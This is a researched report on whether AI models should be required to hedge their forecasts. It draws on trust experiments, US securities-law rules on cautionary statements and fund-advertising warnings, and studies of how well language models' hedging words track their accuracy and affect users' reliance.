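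| What followed the estimate | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| A numerical range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| A sentence about uncertainty | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The sentence reduced trust in both the number and its source, while the range had no significant effect on either. Across four experiments, the sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the range lowered it by 0.15. The sentence lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, and the range hardly changed it. None of the formats ever significantly increased trust.

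Giving a range also did little to reduce trust outside the laboratory. On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a story about UK unemployment. Those who read that the rate was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure about as much as those who saw 3.9% alone. The readers had chosen to take part, and they already had a high opinion of the statisticians.

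Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who hadn't realised a figure was uncertain have good reason to trust it less once they know. But a stock phrase added to every forecast would lower trust in a model's best forecasts as well as its worst. A softer hedge might do no harm, but only because readers overlook it. In two of the experiments, adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure did not make people see it as more uncertain. A model could use such words to satisfy a hedging rule without conveying any uncertainty to its users.

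A second experiment varied the strength of the hedge. Some participants read that the unemployment figure could be "slightly" higher or lower, and others that it could be "a lot" higher or lower. The researchers also halved or doubled the numerical range. Neither change significantly affected how uncertain people thought the figure was. Each person saw only one figure, though, and had nothing to compare it with. Someone who reads many forecasts from the same model may learn what a wide range looks like.

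These figures all described the past or present, and van der Bles and colleagues caution that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to handle. The few results on forecasts conflict. Howe and colleagues found that a range increased trust, but *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study of predicted COVID-19 deaths in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a range than after seeing a single number. A developer therefore can't count on ranges to make users trust a model's forecasts, though ranges would at least give users something to plan with.

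People can acknowledge uncertainty without planning for it. *Lost in Projection* found that 54% of climate risk and vulnerability assessments recognised future sea-level rise as deeply uncertain, but only 8.3% of decisions took that uncertainty into account, and 71% relied on a single projection. The study attributes this partly to poor descriptions of the uncertainty. Telling a planner that "no one can predict the future" doesn't help her decide how much higher than the central projection to build a sea wall.

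## Financial forecasts: cautionary statements set by law

Warnings about uncertainty can protect forecasters as well as inform their readers. When a US company publishes a sales forecast that turns out wrong, its shareholders may sue, but suitable warnings beside the forecast can end the case. The law that allows this defense is the closest precedent for requiring AI models to hedge, although it protects companies that hedge and does not require them to.

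### The 1995 Act

Many companies used to avoid publishing forecasts because of the risk of lawsuits, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Forward-Looking Statements Are Given Safe Harbor by Congress*. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which protects "forward-looking statements" such as financial projections and management's plans.

Under the U.S. Code, a company is protected from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make actual results differ materially from the forecast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates U.S. financial markets, can still act against a misleading forecast. The protection does not cover statements made in initial public offerings or by mutual funds.

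"Actual results may differ" is true of every company's forecasts, so it doesn't identify any important factor. The members of Congress who negotiated the final bill wrote that such boilerplate would not be enough. They wanted companies to give substantive information about what could realistically make the particular forecast wrong. A blanket hedge would therefore not protect a company.

### Warnings that stayed the same

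In Asher v. Baxter International (2004), a federal appeals court considered more specific warnings. Baxter, a medical products maker, had forecast strong growth for 2002 and listed risks such as competing products and regulatory decisions. In July its quarterly results disappointed investors, and its share price fell from about $43 to $32. Shareholders alleged that Baxter had known of serious problems, including a sterility failure that forced it to destroy several batches of a product.

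The court accepted that Baxter's warnings were not boilerplate but refused to dismiss the case. Judge Frank Easterbrook noted that the warnings mentioned none of the problems in the complaint, and that Baxter had left them unchanged after the sterility failure. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the decision requires discovery, in which the company hands over internal documents, unless the warnings had identified the risk that materialised. The court ruled only that the shareholders could look for evidence, and did not find that Baxter had misled anyone.

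Another appeals court had been more lenient in Harris v. Ivax (1999), discussed in FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements*. The court protected a drug company's forecasts even though the warnings left out the large write-down that shareholders complained about. It thought investors had enough notice because they had been able to read about other risks of similar size. It also held that the executives' state of mind is irrelevant once the warnings are adequate, so the Act can protect a company that knew its forecast was false. Most courts that have considered the question agree.

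### Protecting the company and informing the investor

Congress wanted warnings to inform investors as well as protect companies, so it protected only meaningful warnings. But a warning that satisfies a court can still be of little use to an investor. A company's lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because adding one costs almost nothing and omitting one could lead to a lawsuit.

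The Act doesn't require companies to rank the risks or say how likely each one is. Suppose a company lists 30 risks, and its managers think one has a 40% chance of ruining the forecast and the others have a 1% chance each. Including the serious risk should help the company in court, but an investor can't tell from the list which of the 30 it is.

Easterbrook acknowledged that investors would like to see the assumptions and calculations behind a forecast so that they could decide how far to discount it. He thought requiring companies to disclose them would be unreasonable, because much of the information would be more useful to the company's competitors.

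Companies must also describe their main risks in their annual reports. Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them and devoted more of the text to the kinds of risk they faced. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured specificity by how often the text mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts. Markets reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks.

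These results favour targeted hedges over generic ones, but market reactions are indirect evidence. A price change suggests some traders learned something and acted on it. It doesn't show that ordinary shareholders understood the report or made better decisions. Companies with real news also probably describe it in more detail, so the news may explain the reaction better than the wording does. A lack of reaction would be ambiguous too, because traders may already have known about the risk.

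### Does it matter if few people read the warnings?

Supporters of disclosure can argue that it works even when most investors ignore it. If professional traders read a company's warnings and sell its shares, the price falls, so people who then buy without reading the warnings pay a price that already reflects the risk.

Easterbrook used this reasoning in Baxter's favour. The shareholders argued that they had relied on the market price, which reflected the company's optimistic forecasts. He replied that the price must also have reflected the warnings, even if those shareholders had never seen them. Legal protection therefore doesn't depend on whether the investors who lost money saw the warning.

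Having to disclose the main threat to a forecast may also lead managers to make the forecast more modest or not publish it.

Neither argument gives much support for a blanket hedge. Professional traders learn nothing from "actual results may differ", and managers can add it without thinking about the forecast. The first argument also works only where careful readers can move a market price. Someone who asks an AI model whether a shipment will arrive on time isn't protected when other people carefully read the fixed warning under its answers. Mutual fund investors don't get this protection either, because they buy shares at a price based on the value of the fund's investments, which doesn't fall when other people doubt the manager's skill.

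### "Past performance does not guarantee future results"

Fund companies advertise past returns, which readers may treat as a forecast. *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015) cites a survey in which 62% of stock fund advertisements in Money magazine over nine years mentioned past returns. The companies choose to advertise funds that have done well, although high returns are usually due to luck and rarely last. The SEC requires a warning in these advertisements, usually worded "past performance does not guarantee future results".

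*Worthless Warnings* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) tested this warning in an experiment with more than 500 students. Those who saw it were just as willing to invest in the advertised fund as those who saw no warning, and expected the same returns. A stronger version told students not to expect the performance to continue, because funds that have beaten their peers generally don't keep doing so. This worked better, but did not completely stop them from relying on past returns.

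The students already knew that returns were not guaranteed. As Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* explains, readers could even take the standard warning to mean that past performance is a good but not certain indicator of future results. The stronger version corrected the mistaken belief that high returns tend to last. It would probably have less effect outside the experiment, because the students likely read the advertisements more carefully than someone flipping through a magazine would.

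In seven experiments, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021, *Fooled by Success*) similarly found that people preferred funds with longer winning runs even when they saw the standard warning. People understood the warning but didn't apply it correctly. In the first experiment, 167 people compared two imaginary funds with the same average return. One fund's returns had risen steadily for 4, 7 or 11 quarters, while the other's had no pattern.

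A blunter warning, quoted by the USC Marshall School of Business, said that according to scientific research funds do no better than luck, so their past performance "is irrelevant". The warning weakened the preference for long runs, but it overstates the evidence. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite research that found lasting differences in performance between funds, partly because some charge more than others.

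### Telling investors what to use instead

Fees are a better guide to future returns than past performance, because a fund deducts them every year whatever happens in the market. In *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, Newall and Parker asked 1,003 Americans to choose between four funds with similar strategies. The fund with the highest past return (8% a year) charged an annual fee of 2%, and the fund with the lowest (2% a year) charged 0.5%. Each participant saw one of four warnings. The last column gives the average annual fee for each group, calculated from the funds they chose.

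| Warning | Chose the highest past return | Chose the lowest fee | Average fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past performance does not guarantee future results | 43.1% | 12.3% | 1.51% |
| Fees are a permanent loss of wealth | 38.0% | 14.7% | 1.45% |
| Fees are the most important factor in performance | 32.7% | 17.9% | 1.38% |
| Some people invest based on past performance, but low-fee funds do best | 28.4% | 20.7% | 1.32% |

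The last two warnings led to significantly better choices than the standard one. On a $10,000 investment, the most effective warning would save the average person about $19 a year in fees. People who chose a fund at random would have paid an average of 1.25% in fees, less than any of these groups paid. Knowing more about finance didn't help, since financially literate participants were more likely to choose funds with high past returns.

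Newall and Parker's experiment had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the standard wording is better than no warning. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton later had about 1,600 Americans choose repeatedly between a low-fee and a high-fee fund over 60 simulated months (*Persistence is futile*, 2021). According to The Irish Times' *Stocktake*, the standard warning may have made people more likely to chase past performance. One problem is that the warning gives investors nothing else to base a decision on.

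A relevant fact can influence investors when a general warning does not. Taha describes an experiment in which people saw an advertisement for two successful growth funds run by Fidelity, a large fund company. Those who also read that Fidelity ran 30 growth funds were less willing to invest in a new Fidelity fund and less likely to expect it to beat the market. Participants were generally aware that the company had advertised selectively, but apparently allowed for this only when reminded how many funds it could choose from.

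Taha doubts that any disclosure can make mutual fund advertisements of past returns safe, because their purpose is to make an unusual result look typical. Palmiter and Taha (2012), in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*, propose at least a stronger warning and want the SEC to consider bringing back its ban on advertising past returns. Either measure makes sense for a number with little predictive value, but not for a calibrated forecast.

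### Brokers' projections

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, generally bans them from predicting investment performance in communications with the public, rather than requiring a warning beside each prediction. Until recently, its Rule 2210 made exceptions only for illustrations of mathematical principles, certain investment analysis tools and price targets in research reports.

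The SEC approved a fourth exception in October 2026. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, sets out its conditions. A broker may give a projected or target return if it:

- has written policies to ensure that the projection is relevant to the likely finances and goals of its intended audience
- explains the assumptions behind the projection, as well as its risks and limitations
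- keeps a record of where the projection came from

An earlier version of FINRA's rule change would have required brokers to include a prominent, fixed disclaimer that a projection was hypothetical and not guaranteed. FINRA removed this requirement from its 2026 proposal (Mondaq, *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Communications Rule to Permit Use of Projections*). The new proposal at first required brokers to explain why actual performance might differ from the projection, but FINRA dropped this too. It told the SEC in a letter that the requirement might be "too narrow", since different projections may need different disclosures to be fair and balanced (FINRA, 2026).

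This reasoning supports targeted hedges, although FINRA was also responding to industry groups that wanted simpler rules. It also removed an explicit requirement that brokers have a reasonable basis for their assumptions. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objected that FINRA had removed nearly all the safeguards. FINRA answered that its general standards already prohibit exaggerated or unwarranted forecasts, and that it could not think of a projection without a reasonable basis that would comply with them. How much protection investors have lost will depend on how strictly FINRA enforces those standards.

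Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that state securities regulators asked FINRA to let brokers give projections to ordinary investors only when recommending an investment. FINRA refused, but it still expects brokers to keep projections out of mass advertising, because they can't judge whether a projection is relevant to people they know nothing about. A public chatbot also has a mass audience, but unlike a printed advertisement, it can ask each user what they are deciding and what the consequences of a mistake would be.

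## Do models' own hedging words track what they know?

US securities law protects a company whose warnings fit its forecast. A rule that AI models must hedge would likewise be useful only if a model's hedges vary with how likely it is to be right, since the rule would usually leave the wording to the model. Most research on this uses factual questions because researchers can check the answers immediately. The results apply only indirectly to forecasts, where even a well-informed model can be wrong through bad luck.

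### Hedges that models add without being asked

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They told the models to give accurate and concise answers and didn't mention uncertainty. Raters then marked an answer as hedged if it contained wording such as "I think" or "might".

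The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The hedges were somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. But the models hedged only about one answer in six, so most wrong answers had no hedge to distinguish them from right ones.

Sadi and colleagues sum this up with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has less certain wording than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random hedging would score 0.5 and perfect hedging 1, and these models scored 0.56. Their hedging rates imply that in about 70% of such pairs, either both answers have a hedge or neither does.

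The incomplete questions were a good test because a model that answers one has to guess what it is about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

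The raters put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as flat statements, so the study may have missed some information in these milder hedges. The request for concise answers may also have discouraged hedging. But commercial models' hedges are unreliable too. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) analysed five of these models in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* and found that their hedging ranged from perfectly matched with correctness to inversely related to it. They also cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time and hedged only 7.5% of its responses.

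### From words to numbers and back

Even when a model varies its hedges, they can still mislead if the model and the reader use the same word for different probabilities. In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4's median probability for "likely" differed from people's by 15 percentage points, although the two agreed on "almost certain" and "about even". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" also differed by 40 points depending on whether the question was in English or Chinese.

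Newer models are closer to people in the probabilities they attach to hedging words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what chance each of 11 expressions stood for and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. They differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

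The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for both "likely" and "unlikely". The average figures for the two words add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. If a model uses "unlikely" for an estimate of 25%, readers will tend to imagine a smaller chance.

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model matched words to numbers consistently. They gave the model a number and asked for a word to describe it, then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's were within 6.6. Four smaller models were off by an average of 26 to 28 points, worse than the 25 points they would have averaged by always answering "50".

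A model's beliefs about a statement can distort how it interprets the hedging word in it. Petridis and colleagues describe a 2024 study led by Catarina Belem, which found that models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when they believed the statement than when they disbelieved it. People do this too, but the effect was much larger in the models. When a model converts an agency's "likely" into a percentage, the answer may therefore partly reflect whether the model believes the forecast.

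*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models turn numbers into words. The models received sets of 100 simulated risk estimates. For each set, they chose one of seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven terms for how certain the prediction was. The main score, from 0 to 1, was higher when a model used stronger words for larger quantities and used the whole vocabulary.

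GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its words differed from published definitions by an average of only 8 percentage points. Most of the others, mainly small models, did much worse. All nine tended to pick words that overstated the chance, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point. Petridis and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite, so a developer can't assume that a model's words err in one direction.

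GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on the words for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly answered "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the data. The test was partly unfair, because a model lost marks for never choosing "completely uncertain" even though the most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues rescored the answers against the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. The best model could put a given probability into words but was much worse at describing how firm that probability was.

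### The same word on different topics

A regular user could learn what a model means by its hedging words if the model used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict it. For each set of questions, they then averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences that contained a given hedging word, such as "probably".

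These averages predicted the model's confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, with typical errors of 8 to 16 percentage points. On other sets, the errors grew to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5, they rose from 11 to 26. Part of the reason is that the same hedge, such as "probably", tended to go with higher confidence on sets where the model was more accurate.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of that agreement came from counting "no hedge" as one of the expressions. The table shows the average correlation between rankings on different sets, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship.

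| Model | Including "no hedge" | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For four of these five models, whether the model hedged at all was a more reliable signal than whether it used "probably" or "possibly". Requiring a hedge on every forecast removes that signal and leaves only the choice of words.

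### Hedges lost in rewriting

Models often pass on other people's forecasts and can drop the original hedges. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite about 400 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared how certain each original and its rewrite sounded. People often disagree about such comparisons, but the model's judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did.

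Between 38% and 64% of the scientific paraphrases changed how certain the sentence sounded, compared with 44% to 75% when the models rewrote the sentences as newspaper reports. Most models made a text sound more certain about one and a half to two times as often as less certain, though Llama 3.3 more often made the radiology reports sound less certain. Larger models also changed how certain sentences sounded, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 56% of the sentences it rewrote as news.

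In the radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase, and 40% after paraphrasing its own output four more times. Instructions to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing reduced the share of altered news rewrites from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty were then about equally common, so the instructions removed most of the bias but left many individual errors.

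A blanket hedge would not fix these errors. If a model summarises ten findings and changes "may" to "does" in three of them, a closing sentence about uncertainty won't show the reader which three were tentative.

### What prompting achieves

Telling a model to hedge when it is uncertain helps its wording track what it knows, though by very different amounts. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared giving this instruction with asking the question alone. They scored the confidence expressed in each answer using a small model trained on human ratings of hedged sentences. The table gives AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, with results for numerical confidence in the last column.

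| Model | Plain question | "Hedge when uncertain" | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Claude Sonnet 4 improved the most, and the average gap between the confidence its words conveyed and its accuracy also fell, from 54 percentage points to 20. GPT-5's wording hardly improved, although its numerical confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. It could evidently produce information about its reliability that its wording left out. The AUROC figures count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of the gains may come from models refusing more often rather than choosing better hedges.

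*MetaFaith* (2025) uses a different test, comparing a model's wording with the consistency of its answers when researchers ask the same question repeatedly. A score of 1 means the two match, and a score of about 0.5 means they are unrelated. Without special instructions, models scored around 0.5 or lower. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores by up to 0.2, but the exact wording of the request made no consistent difference. Even with the best prompts, the models often failed to hedge when their answers were inconsistent.

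### Training on what a reader would conclude

Developers can also train a model to vary its wording. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a text by whether it lets a reader make calibrated forecasts. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, in these steps:

1. The model writes many paragraphs in response to the same request.
2. A second model merges them into one paragraph and states how confident each claim is, based on how many of the originals made it. If 90% of them name one band as the answer to a music question, the summary gives that band about 90%.
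3. The first model trains on these summaries and learns to write paragraphs that include statements of confidence.
4. It writes new paragraphs, and a simulated reader uses each one to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question.
5. The model receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

The last step grades the reader's probabilities with the log score that Turtel and colleagues used for numerical forecasts. This again rewards confidence where the model has good information and caution where it doesn't, so a model that hedges every paragraph equally scores lower than one whose hedges vary with what it knows.

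Both human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a version trained only to be accurate, and the trained model was at least as accurate. The improvement carried over from trivia to science questions and to biographies, where the model wrote, for example, "I estimate with 75% confidence that he has worked as a chief designer".

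A model could also achieve perfect calibration by giving every claim the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy. Band and colleagues checked for this and found that their trained model used a wide range of confidence levels, which roughly matched how often it was right. The forecasts in the study were guesses at quiz answers, but the method should also work for future events if developers train on questions whose outcomes are already known.

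### Training on the model's own consistency

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a cheaper method that does not require correct answers. They call it faithful uncertainty tuning:

1. The model answers a question ten times.
2. A program compares each answer with the other nine and calculates the share that don't contradict it.
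3. A fixed table turns that share into words, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70%, "very likely" for 80–90% and "certain" for anything above 90%.
4. Another model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers, so that it can later choose a suitable phrase without answering ten times.

On the consistency test that *MetaFaith* also used, the open-weight model OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 with a plain prompt, 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model did almost as well on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Training lowered its accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. A version that gave numbers instead of words scored 0.81, only slightly higher.

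Some of the resulting sentences would puzzle a user. The trained model called its own answer "impossible" 34% of the time and "almost impossible" another 20%, as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." An answer that turns up once in ten attempts is a poor guess, but "I don't know" would convey that more clearly.

A more serious problem is that if a model makes the same mistake all ten times, the method trains it to call the mistake "certain", as Eikema and colleagues acknowledge. With forecasts, the model could learn to overstate its certainty even when its reasoning is sound. If its evidence gives a bill a 70% chance of passing, it might answer "it will pass" all ten times because that is the more likely outcome. Band and colleagues' reward avoids this because it depends on what turned out to be correct.

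### When every answer must have a hedge

The prompts in these studies asked models to hedge when they were uncertain. None of the studies tested a rule to hedge every forecast, but Sadi and colleagues' figures give an idea of what readers would lose. The hedges in their data let a reader separate answers that are wrong 64% of the time from answers that are wrong 40% of the time. If every answer had the same hedge, the reader would know only that 44% of them were wrong.

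The loss would be small for those five models. Their hedges have a resolution of about 0.008 in Murphy's decomposition, or 3% of what perfect hedging would achieve. A model that hedges as well as Claude Sonnet 4 did when asked would lose much more. A blanket hedge therefore loses the least information with models whose wording is already uninformative, and the loss grows as developers improve them.

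The rule does not have to make every hedge the same. Faithful uncertainty tuning attaches a phrase to every answer, and the phrases are informative because they vary. But a strict rule would forbid "certain", so the model would have to describe its most consistent answers as "very likely". It already uses that phrase for answers with 80–90% agreement, so readers could no longer tell the two groups apart.

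## What users do when an AI hedges some answers and not others

Hedging the answers that are more likely to be wrong is useful only if people act on the hedges. Researchers have tested this by showing people AI answers with and without hedges and recording which answers they accept. The experiments use puzzles, medical questions and trivia, so their results apply only indirectly to forecasts.

### Hedged moves in a puzzle

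*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of people solving puzzles with GPT-4.1. The person could see a target pattern of four blocks, and the model could see 24 pieces, many of them alike. The person described a piece, and the model chose one, placed it and reported what it had done. In these recordings, the person could not see which piece the model had placed.

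The researchers showed the recordings to 210 new participants, who took the place of the person giving instructions. For each move, participants judged how likely it was to be right and chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The model had picked the right piece only 36% of the time, so a careful partner would have questioned most moves.

Each participant saw one of five versions. Some read the model's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. Others also saw a precise description of the piece. Two more versions added an expression of doubt to some of the described moves. One hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, and the other hedged wherever the model's uncertainty was high. A final group read the original messages but could see the board.

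| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Share of accepted moves that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 37% |
| Message and description | 79% | 57% | 44% |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 54% |
| Description, hedges placed by the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 41% |
| Original message and view of the board | 65% | 30% | 55% |

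The last column combines the acceptance rates with the model's 36% success rate.

People who read only the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The description helped even without a hedge, because someone who wanted a clockwise spiral could notice that the model had placed a counter-clockwise one. Hedges on wrong moves cut acceptance of errors by another 21 points, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board.

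Each group had only 41 to 43 people, so some of these differences are uncertain. The fall from 57% to 36% was only just statistically significant, and the fall in acceptance of right moves, from 79% to 74%, was not. The researchers also used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, so no real model could place them this well.

Participants also rated how smooth the interaction seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The original messages scored 4.08, the well-placed hedges 3.29 and the visible board 3.00. Participants missed the most errors with the original messages, so a developer who relied on smoothness ratings would choose the version that did worst on catching errors.

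### When the model's uncertainty placed the hedges

For the more realistic version, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 in a separate query how likely each piece was to be the intended one. They hedged a move if the model spread its probabilities widely across the pieces. The table compares how often people accepted the same moves with and without this system.

| Type of move | Description only | With the model's hedges |
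|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

The hedges lowered acceptance of right moves more than of wrong ones. But the 38-point fall for hedged right moves comes from only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues report no separate significance test for it. Neither the fall for hedged errors nor the fall in acceptance of right moves overall was significant. This group did not differ significantly from the description-only group in how well it separated right moves from wrong ones, but it was significantly worse at this than the group whose hedges appeared only on errors.

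The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. The researchers used it to choose which moves to hedge, and 69% of those moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. The model's probabilities separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance on the recordings used in this experiment, and somewhat better on the full set. The result therefore shows what happens when hedges carry almost no information, and hedges from a model whose uncertainty better predicted its mistakes could do more good.

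A separate test suggests one reason for the poor placement. When the researchers added more look-alike pieces, the model made many more mistakes but became only slightly less certain. It often switched its best guess from the right piece to a look-alike, with almost as much confidence. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty would miss many of these errors.

### "I'm not sure, but…" on random answers

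Hedges that carry no information can still improve decisions if people rely on the AI too much. This seems to be what happened in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, the experiment in which first-person hedges made users of a fictional search engine more accurate. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and the search engine was right on four. In the two groups that saw hedges, the researchers hedged a random half of the answers.

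| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" on half its answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" on half its answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |

Only the 9-point gain in accuracy from first-person hedges was statistically significant. Poelitz and colleagues say the experiment found no improvement in accuracy, but the original analysis reports one.

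The search engine was right half the time, and people without it were right 74% of the time, so almost anything that made people rely on it less was likely to improve their accuracy. When some answers had first-person hedges, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, but their accuracy was similar on both, at 76% and 74%. The hedges may have made them more careful with every answer, including the unhedged ones.

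The same caution could do harm if the AI were usually right and its users had no better source, which is often the case with forecasts because nobody can look up next month's outcome. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the search engine again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the version without hedges.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

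*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's information about its own reliability reaches users. The 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation for an exam or trivia question, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

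The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROC scores of 0.75 to 0.78 (0.5 is chance). People who read the models' usual explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the exam questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

In another experiment, the models opened their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of their internal probability. People's confidence followed these words closely. People were also more confident when the explanations were longer, although the extra text did not help them judge which answers were right.

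The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to fit the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy than before and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When it announced the result, UC Irvine (2025) suggested that developers could train models to explain themselves this way. The researchers did not train such a model, though, and no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

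Judging the AI's answers more accurately did not help people answer more accurately themselves, since they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing which other answer to choose. Across the exam questions, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

A forecast user may gain more from the same information. A grower who learns that "no frost tonight" is doubtful can cover her plants without making a better forecast herself, although she still has to guess whether the chance of frost is high enough to justify covering them.

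### What people read into an answer without a hedge

If a model hedges only some of its answers, users may take the others as certain. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) with questions about the capitals of little-known countries. They showed 25 people the beginnings of an AI's replies, such as "I think it's…", without the answers. For each reply, people decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later.

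People relied on 89% of replies that expressed certainty, 86% of plain replies like "The answer is…", and about 10% of replies that expressed uncertainty. They treated plain replies almost the same as confident ones, although the plain replies gave no indication of how sure the AI was. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on those marked as certain.

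Between these extremes, reliance depended heavily on the wording. People relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "Maybe it's" 16%, "I think it's" 44% and "It is likely it's" 68%. Reliance on "It is probable it's" was only 24%, even though people in the 2015 survey of probability words gave "probable" and "likely" the same median of 70%. Each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences mean little. But a model that switched between "probable" and "likely" for variety could change whether users rely on its answers.

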